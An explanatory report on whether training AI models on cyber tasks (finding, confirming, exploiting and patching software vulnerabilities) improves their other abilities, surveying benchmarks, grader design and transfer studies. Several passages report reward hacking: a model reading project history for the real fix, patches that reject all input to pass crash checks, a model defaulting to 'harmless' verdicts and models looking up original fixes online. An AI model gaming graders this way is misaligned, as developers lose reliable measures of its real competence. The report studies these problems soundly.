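# Cyber capability as a horizontal skill: whether training AI models to find and fix software flaws improves their other abilities

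## How models are trained, and what counts as a cyber task

Cyber capability is an AI model's ability to find, confirm, exploit or repair security flaws in software and networks. Such a flaw, called a vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. Some AI developers train their models on vulnerabilities directly. One argument for doing so is that it also makes a model better at ordinary programming, debugging and long jobs with many steps. If that is right, cyber is a horizontal skill, meaning one whose training improves performance in many other areas. Otherwise it is a speciality, and a developer could leave it out with little effect on the model's other abilities.

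### How developers train a model

Training starts with pretraining. The developer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text, using an enormous body of text that includes a great deal of program code. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot but does not reliably do what a user wants.

Everything after that is called post-training. One part is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example solutions. The other large part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task itself, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Post-training can change a model a great deal. The Chinese developer Z.ai used the same base model for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and on the model page *GLM-5.3* it credits every gain to post-training.

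In reinforcement learning, a model makes its attempts in a training environment. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe an environment as the actions open to the model plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task adds an instruction and a grader. A typical coding environment is a copy of a real software project with a bug in it. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands, and then the grader runs the project's tests. To succeed, the model must make certain failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before.

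The grader is nearly always a program, or sometimes another model, mostly because no team of experts could mark so many attempts by hand across thousands of tasks. Common methods compare many attempts at the same task and strengthen what the successful ones did. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries. Mathematics and coding were the first subjects trained this way because a computer can check an answer or run a test at almost no cost.

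A model trained with an automatic grader can learn to satisfy the grader without doing what the developer intended, which is usually called reward hacking. In one case that Barber and Denain mention, a model working on an old copy of a project could look ahead in the project's history and find the real fix. Their interviewees put resistance to reward hacking first among the qualities of a good training environment. One of them, the founder of a company that builds environments, also said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities. The argument about cyber is that training on its tasks does carry over well.

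A developer can also save the successful attempts from an environment as examples for fine-tuning, or keep the environment out of training and use it as a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models. Barber and Denain heard that tasks mostly sell for $200 to $2,000 each, and they cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing costs per task during training. Spending on security tasks therefore leaves less money for other things.

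### One bug, four tasks

A hypothetical program stores the names of a school's twelve classrooms in a list and prints the name of the room whose number a user types. The programmer forgot to check that the number is between 1 and 12, so typing 13 makes the program read the memory just past the end of the list, which holds unrelated data.

**Finding** the bug means reading the code and noticing that nothing compares the number with the length of the list. This is quick in a twenty-line program, but real projects are much larger. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) collected 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects, where the median codebase had 613,227 lines and the median repair changed seven. Checking a find automatically is difficult because the model reports it in prose. In EVMBench, a benchmark on smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain),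 another model compares the report with a list of known flaws, according to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026). That second model can make mistakes, and a real flaw missing from the list earns no credit.

A more reliable way to check a find is to require **confirmation**, an input that triggers the bug. Security researchers call this input a proof of concept. In this example it is the number 13. On an ordinary computer the program might print a few nonsense characters and carry on, so testers build it with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks around risky memory operations and crashes the program with an error report when one of those operations goes wrong. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) scores an input by running it on both the old version of the program and the version its developers later repaired. If the old version crashes and the repaired one does not, the input has presumably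 triggered the flaw that the repair removed.

An input can pass a CyberGym task by triggering the wrong bug, presumably because the repaired version of the program may differ in other ways. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked which bug each of the 1,286 passing inputs from one complete GLM-5.3 run had triggered. They judged that 89 had triggered a different bug and that there was too little evidence to tell for another 10. Counting only inputs judged to have triggered the intended bug lowers the score from 85.3% to 78.8%. In one task, the intended bug was in one part of HarfBuzz, a text-rendering library, but the model's input crashed a different part, which the repaired version happened to fix as well. Language models did much of this sorting, so the exact figures are uncertain. Such errors probably do little harm in training, since the model still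 found a real bug, but they are more of a problem for a benchmark meant to measure whether a model can reproduce a particular one.

A confirmed crash also shows fairly little. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows that someone can reach a bug, but not whether an attacker could do any harm with it. In the classroom program, the worst outcome may well be a line of garbled text.

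**Exploiting** the bug would mean using the stray read to get something the school never meant to give out, such as a password stored next to the list in memory. To check for this automatically, the tester hides a secret where no legitimate use of the program can reach it and sees whether the model retrieves it.

**Patching** means fixing the flaw, here by adding a line of code that refuses any number above twelve. To check the patch, the tester types 13 again to confirm that the crash is gone, then types 1 to 12 to confirm that the right names still appear. Without the second check, a patch that refuses every number would count as a success because it stops the crash. Reinforcement learning with only the first check would therefore reward a model for breaking programs this way.

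Such patches occur in real code, and they can pass both checks when the tests cover too little. Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DeepDiff*, describe a faulty patch for OpenSC, a set of smart-card tools, that rejected every valid name along with the dangerous ones. It compiled, stopped the crash, and passed the project's own tests, because none of them covered the behaviour it broke. To catch such patches, Sarker and Lahiri compare the patched program with the original on inputs that never crashed the original, where the two should behave alike. This raised the share of these behaviour-changing patches they caught from 6% to 64%. The comparison also flags some correct patches, since developers sometimes change harmless behaviour on purpose while fixing a bug.

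The first check, replaying the input that caused the crash, also has gaps. Suppose the classroom program has a "next room" command. Someone who asks for room 12 and then for the next one goes past the end of the list without ever typing 13. A patch that only inspects typed numbers doesn't prevent this, and replaying the old input doesn't reveal the problem. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes this as a general limit of replay checks. Researchers therefore tend to call a patch that compiles, stops the crash and passes the tests merely "plausible", the term in *PatchIsland* (2026). In the *P2Patch* (2026) experiments on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, an automated attacker got around already accepted patches in 41% of runs.

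The AI Cyber Challenge was a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2023 to 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that its organisers awarded one or two points for an input that triggered a crash and three to six for a working patch, reasoning that the input only proves the bug exists while the patch saves a developer the work of fixing it. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs from all the teams, which made it considerably harder for a faulty patch to pass. Although patches earned more points, Shi and colleagues found that AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) produced patches at a high rate and had more trouble finding and confirming the flaws.

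### What the benchmarks measure

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, each based on a known, since-repaired vulnerability in one of 188 open-source projects. Nearly all the code is C or C++, and the flaws are memory errors of the same kind as the classroom bug. In the standard setting, the model receives the unrepaired code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. The score is the percentage of tasks solved, so it usually measures confirmation of a known flaw. Z.ai presents its own CyberGym result as a measure of "vulnerability discovery", but that label better fits a different setting of the benchmark, in which the model gets no description.

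The work still resembles ordinary programming in that the model has to trace a path through a large codebase from where input enters to the flaw. But the overlap is limited. In 2025, Wang, Shi and colleagues tested models that other researchers had tuned for everyday software repair, and those models solved at most 2% of the tasks. Several general models now score around 80%, which leaves less room to distinguish between them. It is hard to say how much room is left, because Ding and Wu found inconsistent materials in 338 of the tasks, or 22.4%. In some of these, the "repaired" version still contains part of the flaw, so an input that should pass crashes both versions and counts as a failure.

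*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) continues past the point where CyberGym stops. It gives the model the flawed code and the patch for 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Lee and Brumley criticize earlier benchmarks for counting a crash as full success, and instead divide the path from a bug to a complete exploit into 16 steps in five tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the bug, gaining limited control inside the engine's protective sandbox, gaining control beyond it, and running code of the attacker's choosing. A program, not a model, verifies every step. The result shows how far a model got, which matters because most of the models tested could trigger many of the bugs but almost none achieved a complete exploit.

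ExploitBench scores from Epoch AI and Z.ai are not directly comparable. Epoch AI publishes the average share of the 16 steps that a model reaches per run. Z.ai pools three runs and counts a step if the model reached it in any of them, so its score is always at least as high as the average of those runs.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers similar ground with more tasks and a time limit. Its 898 tasks come from everyday software, V8 and the Linux kernel; Z.ai used 869 of them in its August 2026 tests. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into a working exploit that retrieves a hidden secret. A second model then reads the record of the attempt to check whether it used the intended flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview retrieved 226 secrets, but only 157 counted as successes because the other attempts didn't use the intended flaw.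 The standard limit is two hours, and Z.ai also reports results at six. More time can mean more successes, so a high score reflects general competence at long tasks as well as security knowledge, and the two are hard to separate. Lee and Brumley allow 300 turns instead of setting a time limit, because a slow connection to a model would count against it.

Measuring whether security training improves other abilities also requires tests that are not about security. One such test is DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, which has 113 long software engineering tasks across 91 open-source projects. Datacurve wrote each task from scratch, so the answers are unlikely to be in a model's training data. A hand-written program checks what the finished software does, without requiring a particular solution, and Epoch AI reports the share of attempts that pass.

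Terminal-Bench tests how well models work through a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with an instruction, an isolated workspace, a set of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Scores can differ greatly between versions. Z.ai gives GLM-5.3 a score of 88.2 on version 2.1 and 28.3 on version 3.0. The benchmark's tasks fall into 16 categories, one of which is security, according to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026). A model that improves on Terminal-Bench after cyber training may therefore owe part of the gain to tasks like those it practised.

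## What the claim says, and what would show it to be true

### Who has made the claim

In business, a horizontal product serves many industries, while a vertical one serves a single industry. No developer or researcher appears to have called cyber a horizontal skill in a published statement, though narrower statements exist.

Wang, Peng and colleagues come closest in *SecureVibe* (September 2026), where they write, "Security training also strengthens general coding performance". They trained Qwen 3.5 35B, a fairly small open model, to write software features that work and are secure. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must resolve a reported problem in a real software project. The score rose from 60.9% to between 63.4% and 65.0%, depending on the training method.

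That still falls short of the horizontal claim. Writing secure code is closer to everyday programming than looking for flaws in somebody else's code is, and 505 of the 1,648 examples in the main fine-tuning set were ordinary feature requests with no security guidance. In a later heading, the same paper says only that security training "preserves" general coding ability.

People who work on cyber training mostly argue for it for its security benefits. In the talk *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, David Brumley (2026), who helped create ExploitBench, discusses teaching models to find and exploit flaws and promises no benefit outside security. He would have a commercial reason to claim wider benefits, because he is chief AI and science officer at the security company Bugcrowd, which supplies some partner companies with up to 10,000 training environments a month. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*,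 the company's November 2026 announcement of a security model, likewise describes the purpose of the training as finding and validating exploitable vulnerabilities.

There is also an argument for "vertical" models, which are built specially for security. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that general-purpose models covered only 4–8% of the flaws in a set of web applications when they could not see the code. Agents built around the working methods of professional security testers detected more than half of the flaws in each family, about four times the rate of general agents. These results don't really contradict the horizontal claim, because a model may need special preparation to be good at security whether or not that preparation helps it elsewhere.

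A broader belief about reinforcement learning makes the horizontal claim somewhat plausible. Epoch AI quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in his review of 2025 that models trained on a wide range of checkable tasks "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans". Vulnerability tasks are checkable and often hard, so they could well contribute to this effect. But so could any other hard, checkable task, and Karpathy's remark gives no reason to prefer security tasks.

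### Four claims that sound alike

Much of the evidence that might be offered for cyber as a horizontal skill supports some other claim. The easiest one to confuse with it is the reverse, that **general training improves cyber ability**. Claude Mythos Preview is an example. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces it as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks", and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic didn't train it on such tasks.

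Training a model to code does not reliably make it better at security work. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training cyber models, compares related models on capture-the-flag contests, where the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Post-training aimed at coding made some models substantially worse at these contests and others clearly better. The report attributes the difference to whether the training data teach the kind of security reasoning that the contest requires. The software-repair models tested on CyberGym in 2025 are further evidence that coding skill does not always transfer, since they solved at most 2% of its tasks.

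Brumley tells the story of Richard Zhu, who moved from mathematics competitions into security, finished second in a large student hacking contest, and within two years won Pwn2Own, a leading professional one. Mathematics may have prepared him well for hacking, but the horizontal claim would need evidence of the reverse, that hacking made him better at mathematics, and the story includes none.

Another claim is that **training on one cyber task improves another**, most often that learning to find flaws also teaches a model to exploit them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for discovery and got a much larger improvement in exploitation than it had intended. The article also mentions rewards for exploiting vulnerabilities, so the model may simply have practised exploitation. The two abilities don't always occur together. According to Brumley, Gemini and Kimi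 models triggered roughly half of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench but never ran code of their choosing, while Mythos Preview triggered 39 and ran its own code in 30. If training on discovery does improve exploitation, that matters a great deal for security, but cyber could still be a speciality whose skills improve one another.

A horizontal version of the claim is that **cyber training improves adjacent abilities**, such as general coding, debugging, code review or operating a computer through a terminal. Patching is both a cyber task and ordinary programming, since a programmer would repair the classroom program in the same way even if the bug had no security consequences. If a developer trains a model on thousands of patches and then finds that it repairs ordinary bugs better, the result is real but unsurprising. A gain in coding after training only on finding and confirming flaws would be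 more interesting, because the model would never have practised writing a repair.

The most ambitious claim is that **cyber training improves distant abilities**, such as mathematics or office work. Such distant transfer seems possible in principle. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, web research and calendars, none involving software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, another test of work on real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The trained model also ran formal tests in 73.3% of its programming attempts, up from 37.5%, and its changes added about a quarter as many lines of code as before.

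Ritchie and colleagues think the model learned to stay on track through long tasks by picking sensible intermediate goals, remembering what it had found out, keeping the overall requirements in view and checking the result. They present this as a hypothesis, since they didn't test which feature of the tasks was responsible. If they are right, searching a large codebase for a flaw might teach the same habits, because it is also long work with many steps. That would support the horizontal claim, but it would also weaken the case for security training in particular, since the length of the work would matter more than its connection with security and a developer could get the same benefit from long spreadsheet tasks.

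### Correlation and dual use

Models that are good at coding tend to be good at security too, which is weak evidence for any of the four claims. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, described improvements in both to a committee of the US Congress in June 2026. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), his testimony, notes that the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rose from roughly 60% at the start of 2025 to around 80% a year later. Over much the same period, AI systems went from finding a single flaw in the database program SQLite, in 2024, to finding about 20 in widely used open-source projects by the summer of 2025.

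Cyber training could have caused some of the improvement in coding. Coding practice could equally have caused the improvement in security, or both could have come from larger models, more computing power and better tools. Taller children read better than shorter ones, mostly because older children are both taller and better at reading. Similarly, a chart of coding scores against cyber scores can't show what caused the improvements, and adding more models doesn't help as long as the newer ones are better at nearly everything.

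A skill can be dual use without being horizontal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains "dual use" by noting that an attacker who identifies a vulnerability can exploit it, while a defender who identifies the same vulnerability can patch it first. Both uses lie within security, so they don't show that the skill is horizontal, meaning that learning it improves the learner's other skills. Picking locks, for example, is useful to both burglars and locksmiths, but learning it probably does little for anyone's carpentry.

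### Measuring transfer

Transfer is the change in one ability caused by training on another. To put a number on it, one has to say what the model would have done with its training time otherwise. For some ability Y, the definition is:

*transfer to Y = expected score on Y with cyber tasks in the mixture − expected score on Y when the same budget goes to a named alternative*

The claim includes the word "expected" because training involves chance. Two runs on the same data produce slightly different models, partly because a model that happens to solve a task early learns from it and otherwise may not. The expected score is the average over many such runs. In a matched-budget comparison like this one, everything apart from the chosen share of the budget has to stay the same, including the base model, the rest of the data mixture and the test conditions.

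In an invented example, a model scores 50.0 on a coding test before post-training. The developer then post-trains three versions of it, spending 90% of the budget in the same way on each and varying only the remaining 10%.

| Use of the remaining 10% | Coding score (invented) | Gain over 50.0 | Transfer from cyber, against this alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks | 61.5 | 11.5 | – |
| Ordinary coding | 60.0 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
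| Office work | 58.5 | 8.5 | 3.0 |

A developer who published only the first row could truthfully say that a model trained with cyber tasks improved by 11.5 points, but most of that gain came from the other 90% of the training. Measured against ordinary coding, the transfer is 61.5 − 60.0 = 1.5 points.

Even the 1.5-point difference may be due to chance. Suppose each score in the table is an average over three training runs, and the scores of runs with the same mixture have a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is √(1.0²/3 + 1.0²/3), or about 0.8. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the transfer stretches from about −0.8 to 3.8, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. If the developer did five runs of each version and found the same averages and spread, the interval would just exclude zero. That comparison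 would take ten training runs, which is a lot for full-size models but more realistic for small ones.

The 3.0-point advantage over office work is large enough to exclude zero with three runs each. The same cyber tasks, in the same model, could therefore give a clear result against one alternative and an inconclusive result against another, which is why the definition requires naming the alternative.

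Cyber training is worth comparing with both ordinary coding practice and training unrelated to programming, such as office work. When the test is ordinary coding, coding practice is the more demanding comparison because it trains the tested skill directly. Beating office work might only show that vulnerability tasks involve a lot of code. If cyber training beats office work but only matches coding practice, it is a reasonable substitute for coding practice. A developer might still want it, since the model would become better at security while improving just as much at programming. If cyber training also beats coding practice, then vulnerability tasks teach something about programming that ordinary coding tasks teach less efficiently, which would be much stronger support for calling cyber a horizontal skill.

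The answer can also depend on the rest of the training mixture. A model that has already trained on a vast number of ordinary coding tasks may learn little from a few more, so almost any new kind of task would look good by comparison. The same cyber tasks might help less than extra coding tasks if the mixture contained little coding. A single result therefore measures the value of adding certain cyber tasks to one mixture, and it may not hold for a developer who uses a different one.

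### Applying the definition

*SecureVibe* reports a before-and-after gain, like the 11.5 points in the invented example. Wang and colleagues give no SWE-bench Verified score for a model trained on ordinary coding with the same budget. Their largest improvement, 4.1 points, looks too big to be noise in the test, since its standard error is about 1.1 given three runs and the standard deviations they report. But the three runs seem to be repeated tests of the same trained model, so they would capture chance variation in the model's attempts but not in its training. Measuring the variation from training would require repeating the training.

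They did run a nearly matched-budget comparison, but it tested whether it helps to include tasks in which the model plans for security or writes security tests. They trained one version on 1,648 examples that included such tasks and another on 1,670 that didn't, with three passes through the examples in each case. On held-out tasks that involve adding features to existing projects, the version trained with planning and testing produced working code 62.0% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the other version and 58.3% for the model before this training. So two training sets of nearly the same size, both mostly about security, moved the same score in opposite directions. It would therefore be risky to generalize about how security training affects coding without saying which tasks the training included.

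Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they had one training run on office work and did not compare it with an equal budget of software engineering data. It is quite possible that 363 software tasks would have raised the SWE-Bench Pro score by more than 5.8 points. The transfer from office work would then be negative relative to that alternative, even though the model improved.

Both studies also started by training the model to imitate a stronger one. Wang and colleagues used examples from GPT 5.6 Sol and MiniMax M2.7, and Ritchie and colleagues used 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6. A weaker model can learn good general habits this way, such as running tests before it finishes, whatever the tasks are about. A proper comparison would take the alternative examples from the same stronger model, so that both sets of examples offer this benefit.

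"The same budget" also needs defining, because it could mean the same number of tasks, the same amount of computing or the same amount of money. Equal numbers of tasks use unequal amounts of computing if one kind takes much longer, and a successful attempt at one of Ritchie and colleagues' office tasks typically ran to between 80,000 and 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Costs may differ too, because security tasks may need scarce experts to build them. The developer can use any of these measures as long as it names the one it chose and holds it equal, but the result may depend on that choice, since a skill might transfer well per dollar and badly per hour of computing.

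The test of Y must contain no cyber tasks, which rules out the overall Terminal-Bench score unless someone removes the security category first. It should also share no material with the training set. Wang and colleagues removed every training task that also appeared in one of their security benchmarks, and they blocked the model from looking up the original fixes online after noticing that it often did so. Choosing the tests before seeing the results also helps, because even if cyber training had no effect, a developer who checked twenty independent abilities at the usual 5% threshold would expect about one to show a "significant" change.

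## Whether vulnerability training teaches models to understand code

A matched-budget comparison could show that cyber training improves other abilities, but it wouldn't explain why, and such experiments are expensive enough that a developer would want some reason to expect a gain. The obvious reason is that looking for flaws teaches a model how programs work. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

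1. Finding and fixing flaws uses skills that other work needs, such as reading large codebases, tracing data through them, forming and testing hypotheses, and persisting over many steps.
2. Training on flaws strengthens those skills, and doesn't merely make the model better at recognising suspicious-looking code.
3. It strengthens them more than ordinary coding tasks would.

### The skills that security work shares with other work

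To find the bug in the classroom program, a model has to see where the typed number enters, follow it to the line that reads the list, suspect that nothing limits the number, and try 13. A programmer works in much the same way to find out why an invoice shows the wrong total. But security work also requires specialized knowledge, such as how a program arranges its memory, and a model may mostly learn that from the training. The software-repair models that did so badly on CyberGym evidently lacked something the benchmark required.

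Models' mistakes suggest that general programming knowledge and specialist security knowledge both matter. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had small models explain their verdicts on C and C++ functions, then sorted the explanations that led to wrong answers. In one test of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 32.0% of false alarms came from misreading the order in which code runs, and 17.7% from wrong beliefs about what library functions do. These two types of error, which concern things any programmer needs to know, accounted for only 6.1% and 5.2% of missed flaws. Across the models, missed flaws more often involved confusion about categories of vulnerability, which is specialist knowledge, or about concurrent operations and objects that the program has already discarded. Another language model did the sorting, so these percentages are rough.

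The task also affects how many of the shared skills a model practises. Many studies of vulnerability detection show the model a single function and ask whether it is vulnerable. The model answers once, without working through a large codebase or running experiments. Such studies can test whether a model has learned to understand the function, but they reveal little about its persistence.

### Recognising a flaw or recognising familiar code

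The main objection to the idea that vulnerability training builds understanding is that models may learn shortcuts. A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason for it. Suppose most of the vulnerable functions in a training set copy text between blocks of memory, while most of the harmless ones do arithmetic. A model could score well by flagging every function that copies text. It would still flag such a function after a programmer added the missing length check, and it would have learned nothing that helps with debugging.

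Huang and colleagues tested for this with two data sets that share the same roughly 24,700 vulnerable functions from real projects. One adds 19,418 patched versions, which are nearly identical apart from the repair, and the other adds 19,418 unrelated harmless functions. They fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each set twice, once to give only a verdict and once to write out an analysis first. GPT-5.4 wrote the example analyses after being given the correct answers.

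They report most results as F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision (the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable) with recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags):

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

After training on unrelated pairs with bare verdicts, Qwen3-8B scored 83.65 on a test of the same kind and raised false alarms on 22.8% of the harmless functions. On patched functions, its false alarm rate rose to 94.4%. The rates for the other four models also rose, to between 94.4% and 95.2%.

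F1 conceals how bad this is. Qwen3-8B still scored 72.69 on the test with patched versions, which sounds respectable. But roughly 57% of the functions in that test are vulnerable, so a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 57%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 73. It is more informative to compare how often the model flags vulnerable functions with how often it flags their patched versions:

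| Qwen3-8B | Flags vulnerable functions | Flags patched versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, with reasoning | 28.2% | 24.8% | 3.4 |
| Trained on unrelated pairs, bare verdicts | 97.5% | 94.4% | 3.1 |
| Trained on unrelated pairs, with reasoning | 63.4% | 59.7% | 3.7 |
| Trained on patched pairs, bare verdicts | 72.4% | 62.5% | 9.9 |
| Trained on patched pairs, with reasoning | 49.3% | 43.0% | 6.3 |

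Training on unrelated pairs changed how readily the model flagged code but hardly changed its ability to tell a flaw from its repair. Reasoning reduced false alarms, but mostly by making the model flag fewer functions overall. Training on patched pairs did teach the model something, since the difference between its flag rates for vulnerable and repaired functions roughly tripled with bare verdicts and nearly doubled with reasoning. The result is still weak, because a model that flags 72% of vulnerable functions and 62% of repaired ones would be of little use to code reviewers.

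The 94% figure may overstate how badly the model fails on code it has never seen. The two data sets share their vulnerable functions, yet the same model flagged 84.4% of those in one test and 97.5% in the other, so the tests must contain different selections. Some functions in the patched-pair test may have appeared in the training data of the unrelated-pair set. If so, the model was partly recognising code it had memorised, though it still overlooked the repair.

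In another test, Huang and colleagues altered the functions without changing their behaviour. They renamed functions and parameters, inserted comments, spaces and line breaks, and added code that never runs. For models trained on bare verdicts, F1 fell by 3.86 to 7.21 points. These models had evidently learned to rely partly on names and layout, although they kept most of their score. Models trained with reasoning mostly lost no more than 1.12 points, but they started with lower scores and so had less room to fall. On unrelated pairs, Qwen3-8B scored 67.43 with reasoning and 83.65 without.

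Scores also varied with the size of the repair. When Qwen3-8B was trained on patched pairs with bare verdicts, its F1 was 50.4 on nearly identical pairs and 63.1 on the pairs that differed most. The model may have been reacting to how much code had changed. However, the paper notes that a one-line repair is also harder for a human expert to spot, and the correlation with repair size was very weak in all five models.

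### Unfamiliar flaws and an unfamiliar language

Training with reasoning looks considerably better in *VulnLLM-R* (2025). Nie, Li and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, analyse each training example up to eight times. They kept only analyses that reached the right answer. Where every attempt failed, they added hand-written advice about that type of flaw and tried again, which produced about 30% more usable examples. The harmless code included patched versions and ordinary functions. An earlier attempt with only patched versions had performed poorly, which they attribute to shortcuts and to patches that didn't fully remove the flaw.

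They then tested the model on types of flaw that were missing from its training, and on Java, a language that was missing too. For comparison, they trained the same base model to give bare verdicts. These are the F1 scores, converted to a scale of 100:

| Test | Trained with reasoning | Trained on bare verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Python, all flaw types | 72.3 | 79.7 |
| Python, unseen flaw types | 71.9 | 49.7 |
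| C, all flaw types | 73.7 | 78.4 |
| C, unseen flaw types | 77.6 | 68.3 |
| Java | 87.0 | 72.7 |

In these figures, the verdict-only version does better than the reasoning version on the full Python and C tests and falls behind only where the flaws or the language are new. Nie and colleagues nonetheless describe the reasoning version as better throughout. The results are roughly what one would expect if the verdict-only version had learned what familiar flaws look like, while the reasoning version had learned something more general about why code is unsafe.

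The gap on unseen Python flaws is large, but the entire Python test has only 142 functions, so the unseen part must be small. The Java examples all come from Juliet, a suite of purpose-written test programs that also supplied some of the C and C++ training data. The Java programs may therefore resemble training examples, which would raise both versions' scores but wouldn't obviously explain the difference between them. The cause of the improvement is also uncertain, because the written analyses contain a lot of information from much larger models that the bare verdicts lack, so the reasoning version had more to learn from.

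Code from working projects is a more demanding test. Nie and colleagues gave the model a tool for looking up other functions, trained it further on examples of that kind of search, and ran it on five projects from the AI Cyber Challenge that they had kept out of training. It detected more of the known flaws than conventional analysis tools, and raised fewer false alarms than two much larger commercial models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scoring was lenient, because flagging any one of the functions changed by the official patch counted as a detection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of the 3,347 functions in one project, and a model that flags so many will catch many flaws by accident. The small model also found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in current versions of five popular projects, which is stronger evidence because it couldn't have memorised the answers.

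Reinforcement learning didn't add to this. When Nie and colleagues continued training on the cases that the larger models had got wrong, their model began to miss far more flaws. It could earn full reward on vulnerable code only by both detecting the flaw and naming its type, and they suspect it learned to call code harmless because that was the safer answer. A grader that checks only the verdict can therefore teach a model to favor one answer without teaching it to understand code.

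### Teaching the parts of the analysis

In *ConceptCoder*, Rahman, Tong and Le (2026) tried to build understanding more directly. Before asking whether a function was vulnerable, they taught models to label individual statements with seven "concepts" that a human reviewer would look for, including memory allocation, freeing memory and checking a bound. A conventional analysis tool supplied the correct labels. In the classroom program, the model would learn to recognise the line that reads the list and detect that no bounds check comes before it. They compared nine open models trained this way, none larger than 8 billion parameters, with the same models fine-tuned on the same functions without the labels.

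On four common types of flaw, the labels raised average F1 from 66.32 to 72.15. On a broader set covering 134 types, the average rose from 55.11 to 58.52, although the seven concepts came from only four of those types. Models that improved more at recognising the concepts also tended to improve more at detecting flaws, as one would expect if learning the concepts helped detection.

The gains were smaller on less familiar flaws. When Rahman and colleagues trained models on the four types and tested them on the broader set, average F1 was 49.1 with the labels and 47.8 without. They also altered the test code by renaming variables and inserting calls that have no effect. They chose names and calls that had appeared only in the opposite class during training, so a vulnerable function might contain names previously found only in harmless ones. Average F1 on this code was 18.3 with ordinary fine-tuning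 and 26.3 with the labels. Even the models trained with the labels still relied heavily on names and irrelevant calls.

Rahman and colleagues also report better scores at predicting which way a program will branch, which tests code understanding outside security. They trained separate models for that task, using different concepts, so the result shows that the method works for two tasks but not whether learning to detect vulnerabilities helps a model predict branches.

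### Repairing flaws

Models trained to repair flaws may also rely on shortcuts, even though they have to write working code instead of giving a verdict. In *SeCuRepair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took ten flaws that existing repair models had patched correctly and renamed some variables in the vulnerable code. The three models they tested, all trained to copy human patches, then failed in 40–70% of cases. Ten cases are very few, but performance also fell in a larger test. After similar renaming, the patches of one of these models, VulMaster, became 14.75% less similar to the human ones on a standard measure.

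Yang and colleagues trained their own model to write a diagnosis first, then used reinforcement learning to reward patches whose structure and data flow matched the human repair, even if the wording differed. The model's similarity score fell by only 3.39% after renaming. As in the detection studies, models cope better with altered code when their training rewards more than surface resemblance. But the automatic scores measure similarity to a human patch, and nobody ran the repaired programs, so the scores don't show how many flaws were fixed.

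*VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 general models the files containing 23 known flaws in Python projects, then ran the original exploits and counted a repair as successful if the exploit no longer worked. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired five flaws, and four of the others repaired none. The paper concludes that vulnerability repair is "not a general skill of LLMs but a frontier capability", meaning one that only the strongest models had in September 2025. Repairs usually failed because the model didn't find the flaw. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed it in 14 cases and wrote a faulty patch in four.

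That conclusion probably put too much weight on the models relative to their working conditions. When Wang, Ma and colleagues let DeepSeek V3 work as an agent, its total rose from three repairs to six, one more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had managed in a single attempt. Its patches tended to filter out dangerous inputs, which blocked the exploits but didn't always remove the underlying cause. The benchmark also didn't check that the program still worked afterwards, so even these low totals may be too high.

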